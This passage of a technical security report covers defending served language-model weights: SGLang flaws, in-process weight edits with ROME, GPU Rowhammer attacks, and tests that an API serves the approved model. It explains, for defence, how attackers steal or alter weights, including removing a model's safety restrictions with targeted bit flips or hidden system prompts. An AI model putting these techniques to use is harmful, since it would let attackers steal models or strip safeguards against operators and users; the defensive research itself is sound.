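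Four of the six flaws concern the delivery of weights or the keys that protect it. One let a stranger run code on the server through the command that loads an adapter. Another let an attacker run code through the command that loads new weights from disk. On servers with no API key, a third let a stranger receive the whole model by using one command to set up a broadcast of the weights and another to start it. The fourth disclosed API keys through a server information page if the operator had set only the administrator's key.

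The last two interact badly. An operator who set no keys exposed the weights, but one who tried to fix this by setting only the administrator's key exposed the keys instead. On the affected versions, the operator needed to set both keys and keep the server off untrusted networks.

MITRE's *CVE-2026-15978* (2026), the official record of the weight-copying flaw, classifies its cause as missing authentication for a critical function. The server transferred weights to another machine as designed, but it never checked whether the caller was allowed to request the transfer. Engineers often build such commands on the assumption that they will run in a private cluster where every machine belongs to the same team. That assumption fails once someone connects the server to a wider network.

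The two code-execution flaws instead come from pickle, a file format that Python programs use to save and exchange data. In an earlier note on SGLang, CERT/CC explains that a pickle file holds both data and instructions for rebuilding the original objects, and that Python executes those instructions when it loads the file. Anyone who supplies the file can therefore run their own code on the machine that loads it. SGLang's adapter loader had a filter based on a list of forbidden operations, but the list was incomplete. The weight loader could fall back to a mode of PyTorch's loading function that accepts any pickle.

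Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting sglang package, versions [0.4.5.post1,]* (2025) describes an earlier case of the same weakness in another of SGLang's weight-update commands, and lists 0.5.4.post1 as the version that fixed it. Less than a year later, two neighbouring commands turned out to have it too. Fixing one command at a time leaves the others exposed as long as the program accepts pickle.

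An operator has to authenticate whoever sends new weights and use a file format that can't run code when loaded. With authentication alone, an intruder who takes over one training machine can run code on every server it updates. A safe file format prevents that, but without authentication a stranger can still install any weights they like.

The official severity scores are a poor guide to which flaw matters most to a model's owner. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-15976* (2026) gives the weight-loading flaw 9.8 out of 10, while OSV's *CVE-2026-15978* (2026) gives the weight-copying flaw 7.5. The scoring formula treats the weight-copying flaw as a disclosure that leaves the system intact, and it does not account for whether the stolen data is a web page or a frontier model.

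### What SGLang has fixed since

OSV's entry, last updated on 12 August, lists 0.5.15 as the last affected version and doesn't list a fixed version. There was no patch when CERT/CC published, so 0.5.15 is probably the newest version anyone had examined, and a server running a slightly later version may still be vulnerable.

The clearest change came with version 1.0.0 on 4 December 2026. Earlier versions accepted the ordinary API key for management commands. According to Local Model Watch's *SGLang v1.0.0公開* (2026), a Japanese summary of the release notes, these commands now need a separate administrator's key, and the server refuses the commands if the operator hasn't set that key. Park's *SGLang v1.0.0 공개* (2026), a Korean guide to the release, adds that version 1.0.0 does not include two security fixes. One stops the server from fetching images and other media from private network addresses,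 which appears to address part of another July flaw.

| Flaw | What an attacker could do | Change in version 1.0.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter loading (CVE-2026-15969) | Run code on the server | Loading an adapter needs the administrator's key |
| Weight loading from disk (CVE-2026-15976) | Run code on the server | Updating weights needs the administrator's key |
| Weight broadcast (CVE-2026-15978) | Copy all the weights | Management commands need the administrator's key |
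| Server information (CVE-2026-15977) | Read API keys | The server hides the keys, also in logs and crash dumps |
| Image addresses (CVE-2026-15974) | Read internal files and reach internal services | A related fix missed the release |
| Optional debugging tool (CVE-2026-15971) | Run code on the server, if the tool is on | No specific fix; operators can leave the tool off |

Local Model Watch gives weight updates, adapter loading, profiling and pausing as examples of protected commands. The two commands that send weights out should also have this protection. An operator can test this by calling both without a key on an isolated test server, which should refuse them.

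The new key controls who can reach the loaders, but it doesn't make pickle safe. In July, CERT/CC reported that the maintainers had begun to replace pickle with msgpack, a format that holds only data, but that SGLang's processes still used pickle by default to exchange messages. Until the maintainers name a version that fixes the two loading flaws, an operator should assume that anyone with the administrator's key can also run code on the server.

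Version 1.0.0 is still a sensible minimum, partly because researchers and attackers have kept finding flaws in the older series. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026) describes another remote code-execution flaw in versions 0.5.10 to 0.5.22, and NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes how an intruder broke into the company in November through a code-execution flaw in SGLang. But the upgrade can remove a layer of protection. Park notes that the new router, the program that distributes requests among SGLang servers, doesn't check clients' API keys or support TLS, the standard way to encrypt a connection and verify the server at the other end. An operator who relied on the old router for TLS needs a separate proxy in front of the new one, because anyone who can watch an unencrypted connection can read the keys sent over it.

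### Adapters loaded while the server runs

An adapter is a much smaller file than a base model. The malicious 35 MB file that Hepburn describes would cross a connection of 10 gigabits a second in about 0.03 seconds, so it won't trigger an alarm set for unusually large transfers. SGLang can also apply different adapters to different requests in the same batch. An attacker could therefore replace one customer's adapter and leave everyone else's answers unchanged, including the answers to the operator's test questions.

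If the set of adapters is small and rarely changes, the operator can load an approved list at start-up and turn off runtime loading. Adding an adapter then requires restarting the servers, which the operator can do a few at a time.

A service that lets customers upload their own adapters should accept only a data-only format and check that the tensors have the expected names, shapes and rank before they reach a GPU. It should also tie each adapter to the account that uploaded it, so that customers can't request each other's adapters by name. These checks make the file safe to load but don't establish how the base model will behave with it, so each approval should name the exact pair of adapter and base model that the operator tested, and should lapse when either changes. A service with 50 adapters that updates its base model every five hours would have to test 50 pairs each cycle, so it would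 probably have to pin its adapters to a base model that changes less often.

### Edits made from inside the process

Malicious code running in the serving process can bypass the delivery channel by changing the weights after the server has loaded them. The checkpoint on disk stays the same.

Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026), in *Hands Off*, demonstrate this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a technique that Meng and colleagues published in 2022 for changing a single fact in a language model. A layer of the network turns an incoming signal *k* into an output *Wk*, where *W* is a matrix of weights. To make one particular signal *k** produce a chosen output *v** instead, the simplest edit is

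*W*′ = *W* + (*v** − *Wk**) *k**ᵀ / (*k**ᵀ*k**)

Multiplying *W*′ by *k** gives exactly *v**. A signal at right angles to *k** produces the same output as before, so most other answers barely change. The full method also adjusts the edit to disturb typical signals as little as possible. The added term is a column times a row, the same form as a rank-1 LoRA adapter, so 8,192 numbers can specify it for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

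Stojaczyk and Tinoco ran this test for their employer, Stealthium, which sells GPU monitoring software. They served a small language model, built to answer a handful of questions, from an ordinary checkpoint. They also installed a malicious Python library that inserted itself into PyTorch. When an environment variable was set, the library edited the weights as PyTorch switched the model to evaluation mode, a step that serving programs normally take before the first request. They ran the same command with the same question twice and got answers with fundamentally different meanings.

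The edit opened no files and started no new processes, the events that conventional security software monitors. It appeared only as a few extra calculations on a GPU that was already busy. To detect such edits, Stealthium uses a sensor that links each GPU calculation to the Python code that requested it. The mechanism is sound in principle, since it follows from how such programs work, and the demonstration shows that an edit of this kind can succeed. But a test on one small model in the vendor's laboratory can't establish how often the sensor would miss an edit or raise a false alarm on a production server with dozens of software packages.

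Attackers have already put malicious code into packages that AI developers install. Stojaczyk and Tinoco cite two cases from 2026, in which altered versions of the lightning and LiteLLM packages stole credentials. The malicious code in lightning ran when a program imported the package, and the code in LiteLLM ran as soon as Python started. Similar code running in a serving process could edit the model's weights. An operator can lower the risk by building the server's software in advance from a fixed list of package versions, checking each package's hash, and denying the serving account permission to install or change packages.

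Comparing the weights in GPU memory with a fingerprint would expose the edit, provided the fingerprint was taken from unedited weights. In this demonstration the edit came before the first request, so a fingerprint recorded on the same server once it was ready would match the edited weights. The operator should instead load the checkpoint on a separate, clean machine with the same settings and take the fingerprint there. Malicious code in the serving process could also report a false result, so the comparison is more trustworthy if another process reads the memory.

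### Building the defences in order

The first measure is a separate management network. Commands that load, send or replace weights should be reachable only from the release system, and traffic between trainers and servers should use addresses that customers' requests can't reach. CERT/CC recommended this separation, which would have stopped attackers on the internet from exploiting any of the July flaws in weight delivery, even before a patch existed. The separation doesn't help once an intruder controls a machine inside the management network.

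Many servers don't need these commands. NVIDIA's *Dynamo v1.3.0*, which coordinates serving engines, puts its reinforcement-learning functions, including in-place weight updates, behind a setting. An operator can keep such functions off on the servers that answer customers and use them only where training requires them. Reading Kimi K2 from disk takes several minutes, by LMSYS's estimate, compared with 7 seconds for a direct transfer. That delay is unacceptable during training, when an update may follow every few minutes. But for a product that receives a new checkpoint every five hours, a five-minute load takes up less than 2 per cent of the cycle, and servers can take turns loading so that users notice nothing. Loading from disk also leaves a file that the operator can test, sign and keep.

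Next, the trainer and the server should authenticate each other. With mutual TLS, each presents a certificate, so a stranger can't pose as either. An administrator's key alone proves only the caller's identity, and sending it to an impostor's address exposes it. Certificates on the web commands don't protect the tensors, which travel separately, so the operator also needs to encrypt that path or use a network on which only approved machines can exchange traffic.

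The third measure is to accept only formats that hold only data. Safetensors, a common format for weights, contains a list of names, types and shapes followed by the numbers, with nothing for Python to execute. The operator should convert files from outside on an isolated machine and have the production loader reject anything else, with no fallback. The operator should also check that the setting took effect. Before version 1.0.0, SGLang only warned about an invalid value in an environment variable and then used the default, so a typo in the value that turns pickle off could have left pickle on. Version 1.0.0 refuses to start if the value is invalid.

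A file in a safe format can still contain harmful weights, so the servers need a way to recognise approved ones. A hash such as SHA-256 gives each file a fingerprint that changes if even one weight does. After a checkpoint passes the gate, a signing service signs its fingerprint with a private key. Each server recomputes the fingerprint, checks the signature with the matching public key, and refuses to load the file if the fingerprint or signature is wrong. The server should load the same bytes it checked, because if it reads the file again after the check, an attacker with access to the disk can swap the file in between.

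Signing is harder for a direct transfer because no server holds the checkpoint in its original form. Each receives slices, which it fuses, rearranges and perhaps compresses to a smaller number format. The operator can instead sign a list of fingerprints, one per slice, and each server can check its slices before converting them. In Hao and colleagues' largest test, each of the 128 serving GPUs received about 62 GB. A processor core can hash very roughly 2 GB a second with SHA-256, so checking one GPU's slices would take one core about half a minute and eight cores about four seconds. The check would slow the transfer noticeably but wouldn't make it impractical.

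The fifth measure is to give only one account permission to change weights in production. The trainer would hand its checkpoint to a release service, which checks the gate's results, requests the signature and updates the servers. An intruder on a training machine could then submit a checkpoint but not install it. The signing key has to stay off the training machines for the same reason. SGLang's administrator key is too broad because it covers weight updates, adapters, profiling and pausing. A monitoring tool given the key to run a profile could also replace the model. A proxy can solve this by holding the key and letting each account use only the commands it needs.

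Finally, every change should be logged on a separate machine, where the servers can add entries but not edit them. A useful entry gives the time, the account, the server, the fingerprints before and after, and the approval that permitted the change. A version label isn't enough, because in LMSYS's procedure the trainer sets it in a separate command after writing the weights, so somebody who skips that command leaves the old label on a new model. Edits made from inside the process and attacks that flip bits in memory leave no entry.

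### What a signature cannot show

A valid signature proves that somebody with the private key signed exactly these weights, not that the weights are good. If an attacker poisons the feedback and the resulting checkpoint passes the gate, the signing service will sign it. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o would have carried a valid signature, because OpenAI built it, tested it and chose to release it.

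A signature also stays valid after the operator withdraws a checkpoint, so an attacker who can't forge signatures could still reinstall a checkpoint that the operator withdrew because it was poisoned. To prevent this, the signed record needs a version number, and the servers need a current list of the versions they may load. The list must let the operator deliberately return to an older checkpoint in an emergency, which a rule that versions may only increase would prevent. A short list of permitted fingerprints, signed again each day, allows this, but the servers can't load anything if the signing service is down for more than a day.

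Signed records are more useful after a poisoning if they describe how each checkpoint was produced. The signing service can include the fingerprint of the previous checkpoint, the batches of feedback used in the update and the results of the gate. If the operator later traces an attack to one batch, they can use these records to find every checkpoint that descends from it and the servers that loaded any of those checkpoints.

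## Protecting weights in memory from bit flips

A server can check a checkpoint's signature when it loads the weights, but this doesn't detect later changes in GPU memory. A Rowhammer attack changes data in memory without writing to it, so write permissions on the weights don't stop it. The published GPU attacks all require the attacker to run a program on the GPU, which an account that can only send prompts doesn't allow.

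### How repeated access flips a bit

GPUs use DRAM, a type of memory that stores each bit as electric charge in a cell. The cells form rows, and the rows form banks. On NVIDIA's RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of memory, a row holds 2 KB, or 1,024 weights at two bytes each, and a bank has about 65,000 rows. To read any data, the memory has to open the whole row that holds it. Opening a row drains a little charge from the rows beside it. This is normally harmless, because the memory restores the charge in every row many times a second. But if a program opens one row often enough between two of these refreshes, a weak cell nearby can flip from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1.

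Researchers have studied this effect in ordinary computer memory since 2014. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to produce it on a separate graphics card. The weakest cell they found on an A6000 flipped after about 12,300 openings of a nearby row. Their program could open rows in one bank about 393,000 times in the 23 milliseconds between refreshes of each row.

That would be plenty for a single row, but as a defence the memory tracks up to 16 frequently opened rows per bank and gives their neighbours an extra refresh. The researchers overloaded the tracker with decoy rows, which used up most of the openings. Spread over 24 rows, 393,000 openings come to about 16,400 each, only a third more than it takes to flip the weakest cell. This small margin probably explains why they found just eight flips in four banks, after 30 hours of testing per bank.

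### Why one bit can ruin a model

A 16-bit floating-point number has one sign bit *s*, five exponent bits that form a whole number *E*, and ten fraction bits that form a whole number *F*. For *E* from 1 to 30, its value is

(−1)^*s* · 2^(*E* − 15) · (1 + *F*/1024)

The number 0.5 has *s* = 0, *E* = 14 and *F* = 0. In binary, 14 is 01110. Flipping the first digit gives 11110, which is 30, so the value becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768.

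| Bit flipped in 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.5005 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Top exponent bit | 32,768 |

A layer of a network adds up many products of weights and signals, so a weight that is 65,536 times too large dominates the sum. All weights between −2 and 2 have a 0 in the top exponent bit, so most weights in a typical network can be corrupted this way, but only by a flip from 0 to 1.

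The damage from a bit flip depends on the number format. In bfloat16, a format common in language models, the exponent has eight bits, and flipping the highest one turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. A model that stores its weights as 8-bit whole numbers is less vulnerable, because one flip changes a weight by at most 128 steps, about half the format's range. But such a model usually also stores floating-point scale factors, which remain vulnerable.

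In the GPUHammer tests, two of the eight flips hit the top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight. The researchers used these two flips against five image classifiers: AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet50, DenseNet161 and InceptionV3. They made 50 attempts per model, which took about half an hour, moving the model in memory so that the flip hit a different weight each time. The most damaging attempt on each model cut its accuracy to about 0.1 per cent, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. The models' original accuracies ranged from 57 to 80 per cent. On average, it took eight attempts to cut a model's accuracy by more than 99 per cent. Two other flips, which hit fraction bits, changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

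The attacker and the victim took turns on the same GPU, with error correction switched off. They also shared a memory manager that immediately reuses freed memory, so the attacker could free the block with the weak cell just before the victim's model loaded.

### From damaging a model to controlling the machine

Three attacks published in April 2026 flipped bits in the GPU's page tables instead of in a model. A page table lists where each block of a program's data is in physical memory. Each program has its own table, which keeps the program out of other programs' data. If a bit in one entry flips, the entry points to a different block. In all three attacks, the attacker arranges for that block to hold part of their own page table, which they can then edit like ordinary data. The edited entries can point anywhere, so the attacker's program can read and write all of the GPU's memory.

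The GPU can also reach the main memory of its host computer. A hardware component called the IOMMU can restrict the GPU to approved areas, but many computers leave it off by default. *GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues) and *GeForge* (Wan, Guo and colleagues) gained access to the host's memory with the IOMMU off. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) succeeded with it on, by changing data in an area that the GPU may legitimately use to communicate with its driver, the software that controls it. The driver used those values without checking them, which let the attacker take full control of the host.

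GPUBreach needed few bit flips. The researchers found 34 in six memory banks of an A6000 GPU. Nine were usable, about one for every three hours of testing. Once they had a usable flip, they took control of the GPU's memory in 17 seconds on average.

GDDRHammer made flips easier to find. Hu and colleagues tested 25 GPUs and found that nearly all the A6000s among them were vulnerable, with an average of 129 flips per bank. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), GeForge produced 1,171 flips on a consumer RTX 3060 and 202 on an A6000. These totals depend on how much memory the researchers tested, so flips per gigabyte are easier to compare.

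| Attack | Flips per GB on an A6000 | What the attacker gains | Works with error correction on | Reaches the host with the IOMMU on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | A damaged model | No | Not attempted |
| GeForge | 18 | Control of GPU and host | No | No |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Control of GPU and host | No | Yes |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Control of GPU and host | No | No |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Control of GPU and host | Yes | Yes |

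These figures come from *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the newest of the five attacks. Its figure for GDDRHammer corresponds to 94.8 flips per bank, somewhat below the average that Hu and colleagues report.

An attacker who controls the GPU's memory can copy a running model's weights as well as poison them. The GPUBreach attack copied the weights of language models with about seven billion parameters, about 16 GB each, in a minute and a half. Simple statistics of the copied weights were enough to identify which of four model families a model belonged to, even after fine-tuning.

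Researchers have also damaged models without changing their weights, so a check of the weights would not have detected the attack. PyTorch uses an NVIDIA library called cuBLAS for matrix calculations, and the library's code sits in GPU memory while a model runs. Changing one instruction in that code cut the accuracy of five image classifiers to about 0.1 per cent. The models didn't crash, still returned valid labels and took about as long as before.

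### How GPUThor gets past error correction

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra bits that reveal whether data has changed. Lin and colleagues infer that the A6000 keeps one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data, so each extra byte protects a group of eight 16-bit weights. If one bit in a group flips, the card corrects it. If two flip, the card detects the error but can't repair it, so it stops every program and needs a reset. Three flips can look like a single flip somewhere else, so the card "corrects" a fourth bit and continues with wrong data.

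Earlier attacks produced too few flips for two or three to land in the same group. GPUThor opens the rows next to its target up to 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer, while still using decoys to evade the tracker. With ECC off, it produced between 72,768 and 377,552 flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards. Across 16 banks, 387 groups had two flips and two groups had three.

The researchers tested four banks of an A6000 with ECC on and caused 94 detected errors and one silent error. That is about one crash an hour. If each reset takes 20 minutes, a typical figure for cloud machines, the attacker can keep the server offline for more than five hours a day.

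Both kinds of error also let the researchers take control of the host. After the card detects an error, running programs continue for up to 10 milliseconds and can use a corrupted page table during that time. That was long enough for the attack to work when the IOMMU was off. The silent error caused no crash and worked with the IOMMU on. Finding suitable flips took four days, and the final attack took less than two minutes. With ECC off, the whole process took about a minute on each of the four cards.

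So ECC still slows an attacker considerably, but NVIDIA's recommendation to rely on it as the main defence no longer holds for these cards.

### Random damage and targeted changes

An attacker who only wants to wreck a model can flip bits in any weight. The damage is easy to notice because the model's answers become useless, and the operator can repair it by reloading the checkpoint. A targeted change, such as removing a model's refusals while it otherwise works normally, is harder to notice. It is also harder to make, because the attacker has to flip particular bits.

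A rough calculation shows how much harder it is to flip a particular bit. The driver normally places data in 2 MB blocks, each containing 16.8 million bits. Assume the attacker can influence which block a weight lands in, but not its position within the block. The attack then requires a weak cell at exactly that position in one of the card's blocks. At GPUHammer's rate, a 48 GB card has about 770 weak cells, and the chance that one is in the right position is about 1 in 22,000. At GPUThor's rate, the card has 5.5 million weak cells and the chance is about 28 per cent, falling to 0.2 per cent if the attack needs five particular bits.

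This assumes that weak cells are evenly spread and can flip in the required direction. A memory manager that moves data in smaller steps, like the one in the GPUHammer tests, makes a match more likely. Attackers can also improve their odds by choosing targets from the bits they can flip on their card.

In a simulated attack, researchers change the bits in software instead of causing flips in hardware. A simulation shows which changes would harm a model, but the number of flips it needs is weak evidence of whether real hardware could produce them. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong and colleagues, 2019) found by simulation that one well-chosen flip could cut an image model's accuracy by up to 99 per cent, and that almost half of all weights were vulnerable. GPUHammer confirmed the basic effect in hardware six years later.

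*PrisonBreak* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2025) describes how to remove a language model's safety restrictions with at most 25 targeted bit flips. Lin and colleagues write that earlier researchers had already used Rowhammer on a GPU to jailbreak a language model. To choose which bits to flip, an attacker generally needs a copy of the weights, which is easy to get for an open model but not for a proprietary one.

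The page-table attacks remove both obstacles, because one suitable flip gives the attacker access to all of the GPU's memory, including the weights. The attacker can then copy the model, work out elsewhere what to change, and write the change directly into memory without flipping any of the model's own bits. A low number of flips per gigabyte therefore doesn't protect a model against targeted changes if the attacker can flip a suitable bit in the page tables.

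### Which GPUs are exposed

The confirmed cases all involve NVIDIA Ampere-generation cards with GDDR6 memory. The affected cards are the RTX 3060 and the workstation cards A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. Cloud companies rent out such cards, which have enough memory to serve small and medium-sized open models.

Large data-centre GPUs such as the A100 and H100 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks the memory chips. GPUHammer produced no flips in four banks of an A100, and GPUThor produced none on an A30, a smaller data-centre card with HBM. An operator serving a frontier model on HBM cards therefore faces no demonstrated Rowhammer attack on its weights. GPUThor also produced no flips on an RTX 4090 or on several other GDDR6 cards, including the A10, L4 and L40 data-centre models.

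These negative results are weak evidence of immunity. GPUThor tested only 1 GB of memory on each of these other cards. In earlier laboratory tests with special equipment, bits in HBM2 chips did flip after a row was opened about 20,000 times. The newest memory, HBM3 and GDDR7, has error correction inside the chips, which can hide single flips from researchers. On the A6000, the best published attack went from 16 flips per gigabyte to more than 114,000 in just over a year, though the hardware hadn't changed.

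### Defences and what they cost

**Error correction** is the first setting to check, because it stops four of the five attacks. The GPUHammer researchers found that, on an A6000, it used 6.5 per cent of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 per cent. Some cloud companies leave it off to avoid losing this memory and speed. The GPUBreach researchers found two that left it off by default, and the company that rented cards to the GPUThor researchers didn't let customers turn it on. Many desktop and laptop cards don't offer it, and the GPUBreach researchers told The Hacker News that they knew of no defence for those cards.

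ECC also produces evidence of an attack. The card counts the errors it corrects and records those it can't, so an operator can set an alarm for a jump in either number. The alarm should go off at the first unusual rise, because the count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand and silent errors aren't recorded as uncorrectable.

**Giving each customer a whole GPU** keeps one customer's program away from another's weights, but leaves capacity unused whenever a customer doesn't need the full card. It doesn't help if an intruder is already running a program on the server, even without special permissions. Turning on the IOMMU limits how far such an intruder can get into the host, but doesn't protect weights in the GPU's own memory.

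**Periodic checksums** can find damaged weights. As with edits made from inside the serving process, the operator compares the weights in GPU memory with fingerprints from a clean load, in this case one block at a time. An A6000 can read about 768 GB a second, or its entire memory in around 0.06 seconds. A check every minute would use about 0.1 per cent of the card's time if the fingerprint calculation kept up with the memory. Users could still receive wrong answers for up to a minute. With one fingerprint per 2 MB block, a 16 GB model needs about 8,000 fingerprints, and the server can repair a damaged block by reloading it alone.

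A simpler check is to look for any weight larger than the largest one in the approved checkpoint. It would catch the flips that ruined the five classifiers in the GPUHammer tests but would miss small changes.

Neither test detects altered library code. To catch it, the server can regularly run the model on a few questions with known answers. A model with 0.1 per cent accuracy would fail almost all of them, though a carefully targeted change might pass. Checksums are good at catching random damage but much weaker against the page-table attacks, because an attacker who controls the GPU's memory can restore the original weights just before a check.

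Reloading the weights doesn't repair the weak cell, so the attacker can flip it again. After an unexplained change, the operator should stop all other programs on the card and take it out of service until the cause is clear.

**Changes by manufacturers** would address the cause. NVIDIA could alter its driver to store page tables away from users' data and to check every value that comes from the GPU. The GPUBreach paper recommends both, and neither requires new hardware. Refreshing memory more often is less practical. By the arithmetic above, the A6000 would have to refresh about nine times as often to keep GPUThor below 12,300 openings, and it can't serve data from rows it is refreshing. Future memory chips could count how often each row opens and refresh its neighbours before their bits flip, so decoys would have no limited tracker to overload.

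## Checking that the served model is the approved one

Comparing the weights in memory with approved fingerprints doesn't catch altered library code, a changed system prompt or a routing mistake, so operators also need to test the model's outputs. Customers can't read the server's memory, so they can usually check the model only through such tests.

An operator can log the full input, the random seed, the server that answered and the software it ran. The operator can also rerun any request on a trusted reference, a protected copy of the approved model. A customer receives text, a model name and sometimes the probabilities of a few tokens.

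A model's name is weak evidence of which model is being served. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer their own models through an API and found that none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model behind the API was the one described in the company's safety documents. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while it replaced the model behind it several times. OpenAI returns a code with each answer, meant to identify the system's configuration. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) collected 69,600 observations of this code for six model names over two months and concluded that it was too unstable to serve this purpose for any of them, including dated versions.

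The hosting company Replicate does better by labelling each version with a hash of its contents, although customers still have to trust Replicate to run the version it names. Testing can also bring legal trouble, because six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking or competitive use in terms that could cover an outside audit.

### Why the same model gives different answers

The first reason is deliberate. A model gives each possible next token *i* a score ℓ*ᵢ*, and the engine picks a token at random with probability

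*pᵢ* = *e*^(ℓ*ᵢ*/*T*) / Σ*ⱼ* *e*^(ℓ*ⱼ*/*T*)

The temperature *T* controls how random the choice is. If only two tokens are plausible and their scores differ by 0.41, the engine picks the higher-scoring one 60 per cent of the time at *T* = 1 and 98 per cent of the time at *T* = 0.1. At *T* = 0 it always picks the highest-scoring token, which should give the same answer every time.

In practice, the same model can answer the same prompt differently because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the example of (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰, which a computer evaluates as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The order of additions inside a model depends on how many requests the engine has combined into one batch. Willison (2025) quotes researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines, who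 conclude that answers vary mainly because server load, and therefore batch size, changes.

Other customers' traffic can therefore change the scores slightly. If two tokens are nearly tied, a slight change can alter which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then continues from different text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model with 235 billion weights received the same prompt 1,000 times at *T* = 0 and gave 80 different answers.

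Different GPUs and software versions also add numbers in different orders, which causes more variation. Engineers can write calculations that give the same result at any batch size, but this guarantees identical answers only on the same hardware and software. Testers usually have to check whether the served model's answers differ from the approved model's by more than the approved model's answers differ from one another.

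### Replaying requests on a trusted reference

An operator can remove most of the randomness by reusing the seed. Engines such as vLLM usually pick the token with the highest value of ℓ*ᵢ* + *T* · *gᵢ*, where *gᵢ* is a random number generated from the seed. Karvonen and colleagues feed a logged prompt and answer to the trusted reference, recreate the same random numbers and check which token the reference would have picked at each position. The score for each position is

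*δ* = (ℓ*ᵣ* + *T* · *gᵣ*) − (ℓ*ₛ* + *T* · *gₛ*)

Here *r* is the token the reference chose and *s* is the token the server sent. If they match, *δ* is zero. A *δ* of 0.01 probably means that rounding decided a near tie, but a *δ* of 3 needs another explanation.

More than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. The researchers averaged the scores over many tokens and measured how well the average separated honest from altered set-ups at false-alarm rates of up to 1 per cent. About 300 tokens were enough to detect a model whose weights had been quantised (compressed) from 16 bits each to 4. Storing the KV cache in 8 bits, a subtler change, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

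The reference should run on the same type of hardware as the server. When the researchers accepted honest runs from several GPU setups as normal, their basic score could no longer detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 in the largest model they tested. A second version of the method compares compressed copies of the model's internal signals. This version needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights, but it requires the serving engine to save the signals, and it doesn't check how the engine chose its tokens.

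During replay, the reference model processes a finished answer all at once, which is three to five times as fast as generating it. Checking 1 per cent of traffic would therefore take well under 1 per cent of the computation used for serving. The operator should record answers at the gateway to the customer, because an intruder on the server could otherwise log the correct answer and send a different one.

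Customers can use the same method if the weights are public. They send requests at *T* = 0, which needs no seed, and replay the answers on their own copy.

### Comparing two sets of answers

For a closed model, an outsider can only compare answers statistically. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, gave this problem its name and its standard form. They collect answers to the same prompts from an API and from a source they trust, which can be the same API at an earlier date. The similarity *k* of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token or character. The test then calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

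MMD = (average *k* within the trusted set) + (average *k* within the API's set) − 2 · (average *k* between the sets)

If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets are as similar as answers from the same set, and the result is close to zero. The test shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates the result each time to show how large it can get by chance.

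With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent against changes such as quantisation and watermarking, with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Power is the probability of detecting a real change. After 42 steps of fine-tuning, the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model, so it tends to alter answers on unrelated subjects too.

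In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models (an endpoint is an address at which a company serves one model), with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published.

Later results are less encouraging. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the MMD test detected quantised versions of smaller models less than 20 per cent of the time, and that different serving software can make the same model look like two different models. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that checks how each API answer ranks among answers from a local copy of the model. It beat the MMD test in most settings and was the best at detecting a hidden system prompt that removes a model's restrictions. But no method in the comparison reliably detected 8-bit versions of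 two of the three models tested.

Replacing the whole model is easier to detect. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, study relays, which resell access to other companies' models. Their test asks a model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, since each model has its own favourites. It sends five such prompts 50 times each and compares the counts with stored ones from the official API:

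χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

It then combines the five results so that a very unusual result on one prompt can raise the alarm. The researchers tried all 240 ways of passing off one of 16 models as another, including models from the same family. For the four claimed models they studied in detail, more than 99.5 per cent of decisions were correct with the false-alarm rate set to 5 per cent. Each audit cost at most 5 cents, after a one-off cost of at most 96 cents to build the reference.

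Harmless settings can also trigger an alarm in this test. When the researchers kept GPT-6 Sol but gave it a persona or a long neutral introduction, every audit raised an alarm. Even small changes often raised alarms for three of the four models. An alarm therefore shows that the service behaves differently, but not necessarily that the model has changed. Substitution does seem common among unofficial resellers, since 11 of the 24 endpoints in *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) failed an identity check.

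### Watching for small changes

Some APIs return the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These numbers contain much more information than the token itself. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", ask for one token and repeat this ten times. For each token that appears in the results, they average its log probability *a* before and after the suspected change. The statistic is the mean gap over all *m* tokens:

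*S* = (1/*m*) · Σ*ᵢ* | *aᵢ*(before) − *aᵢ*(after) |

Shuffling again shows how large *S* can be by chance. The method detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning but was much weaker against fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter. In one small model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 1/3,000 as far as an ordinary step did. An hourly check costs 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

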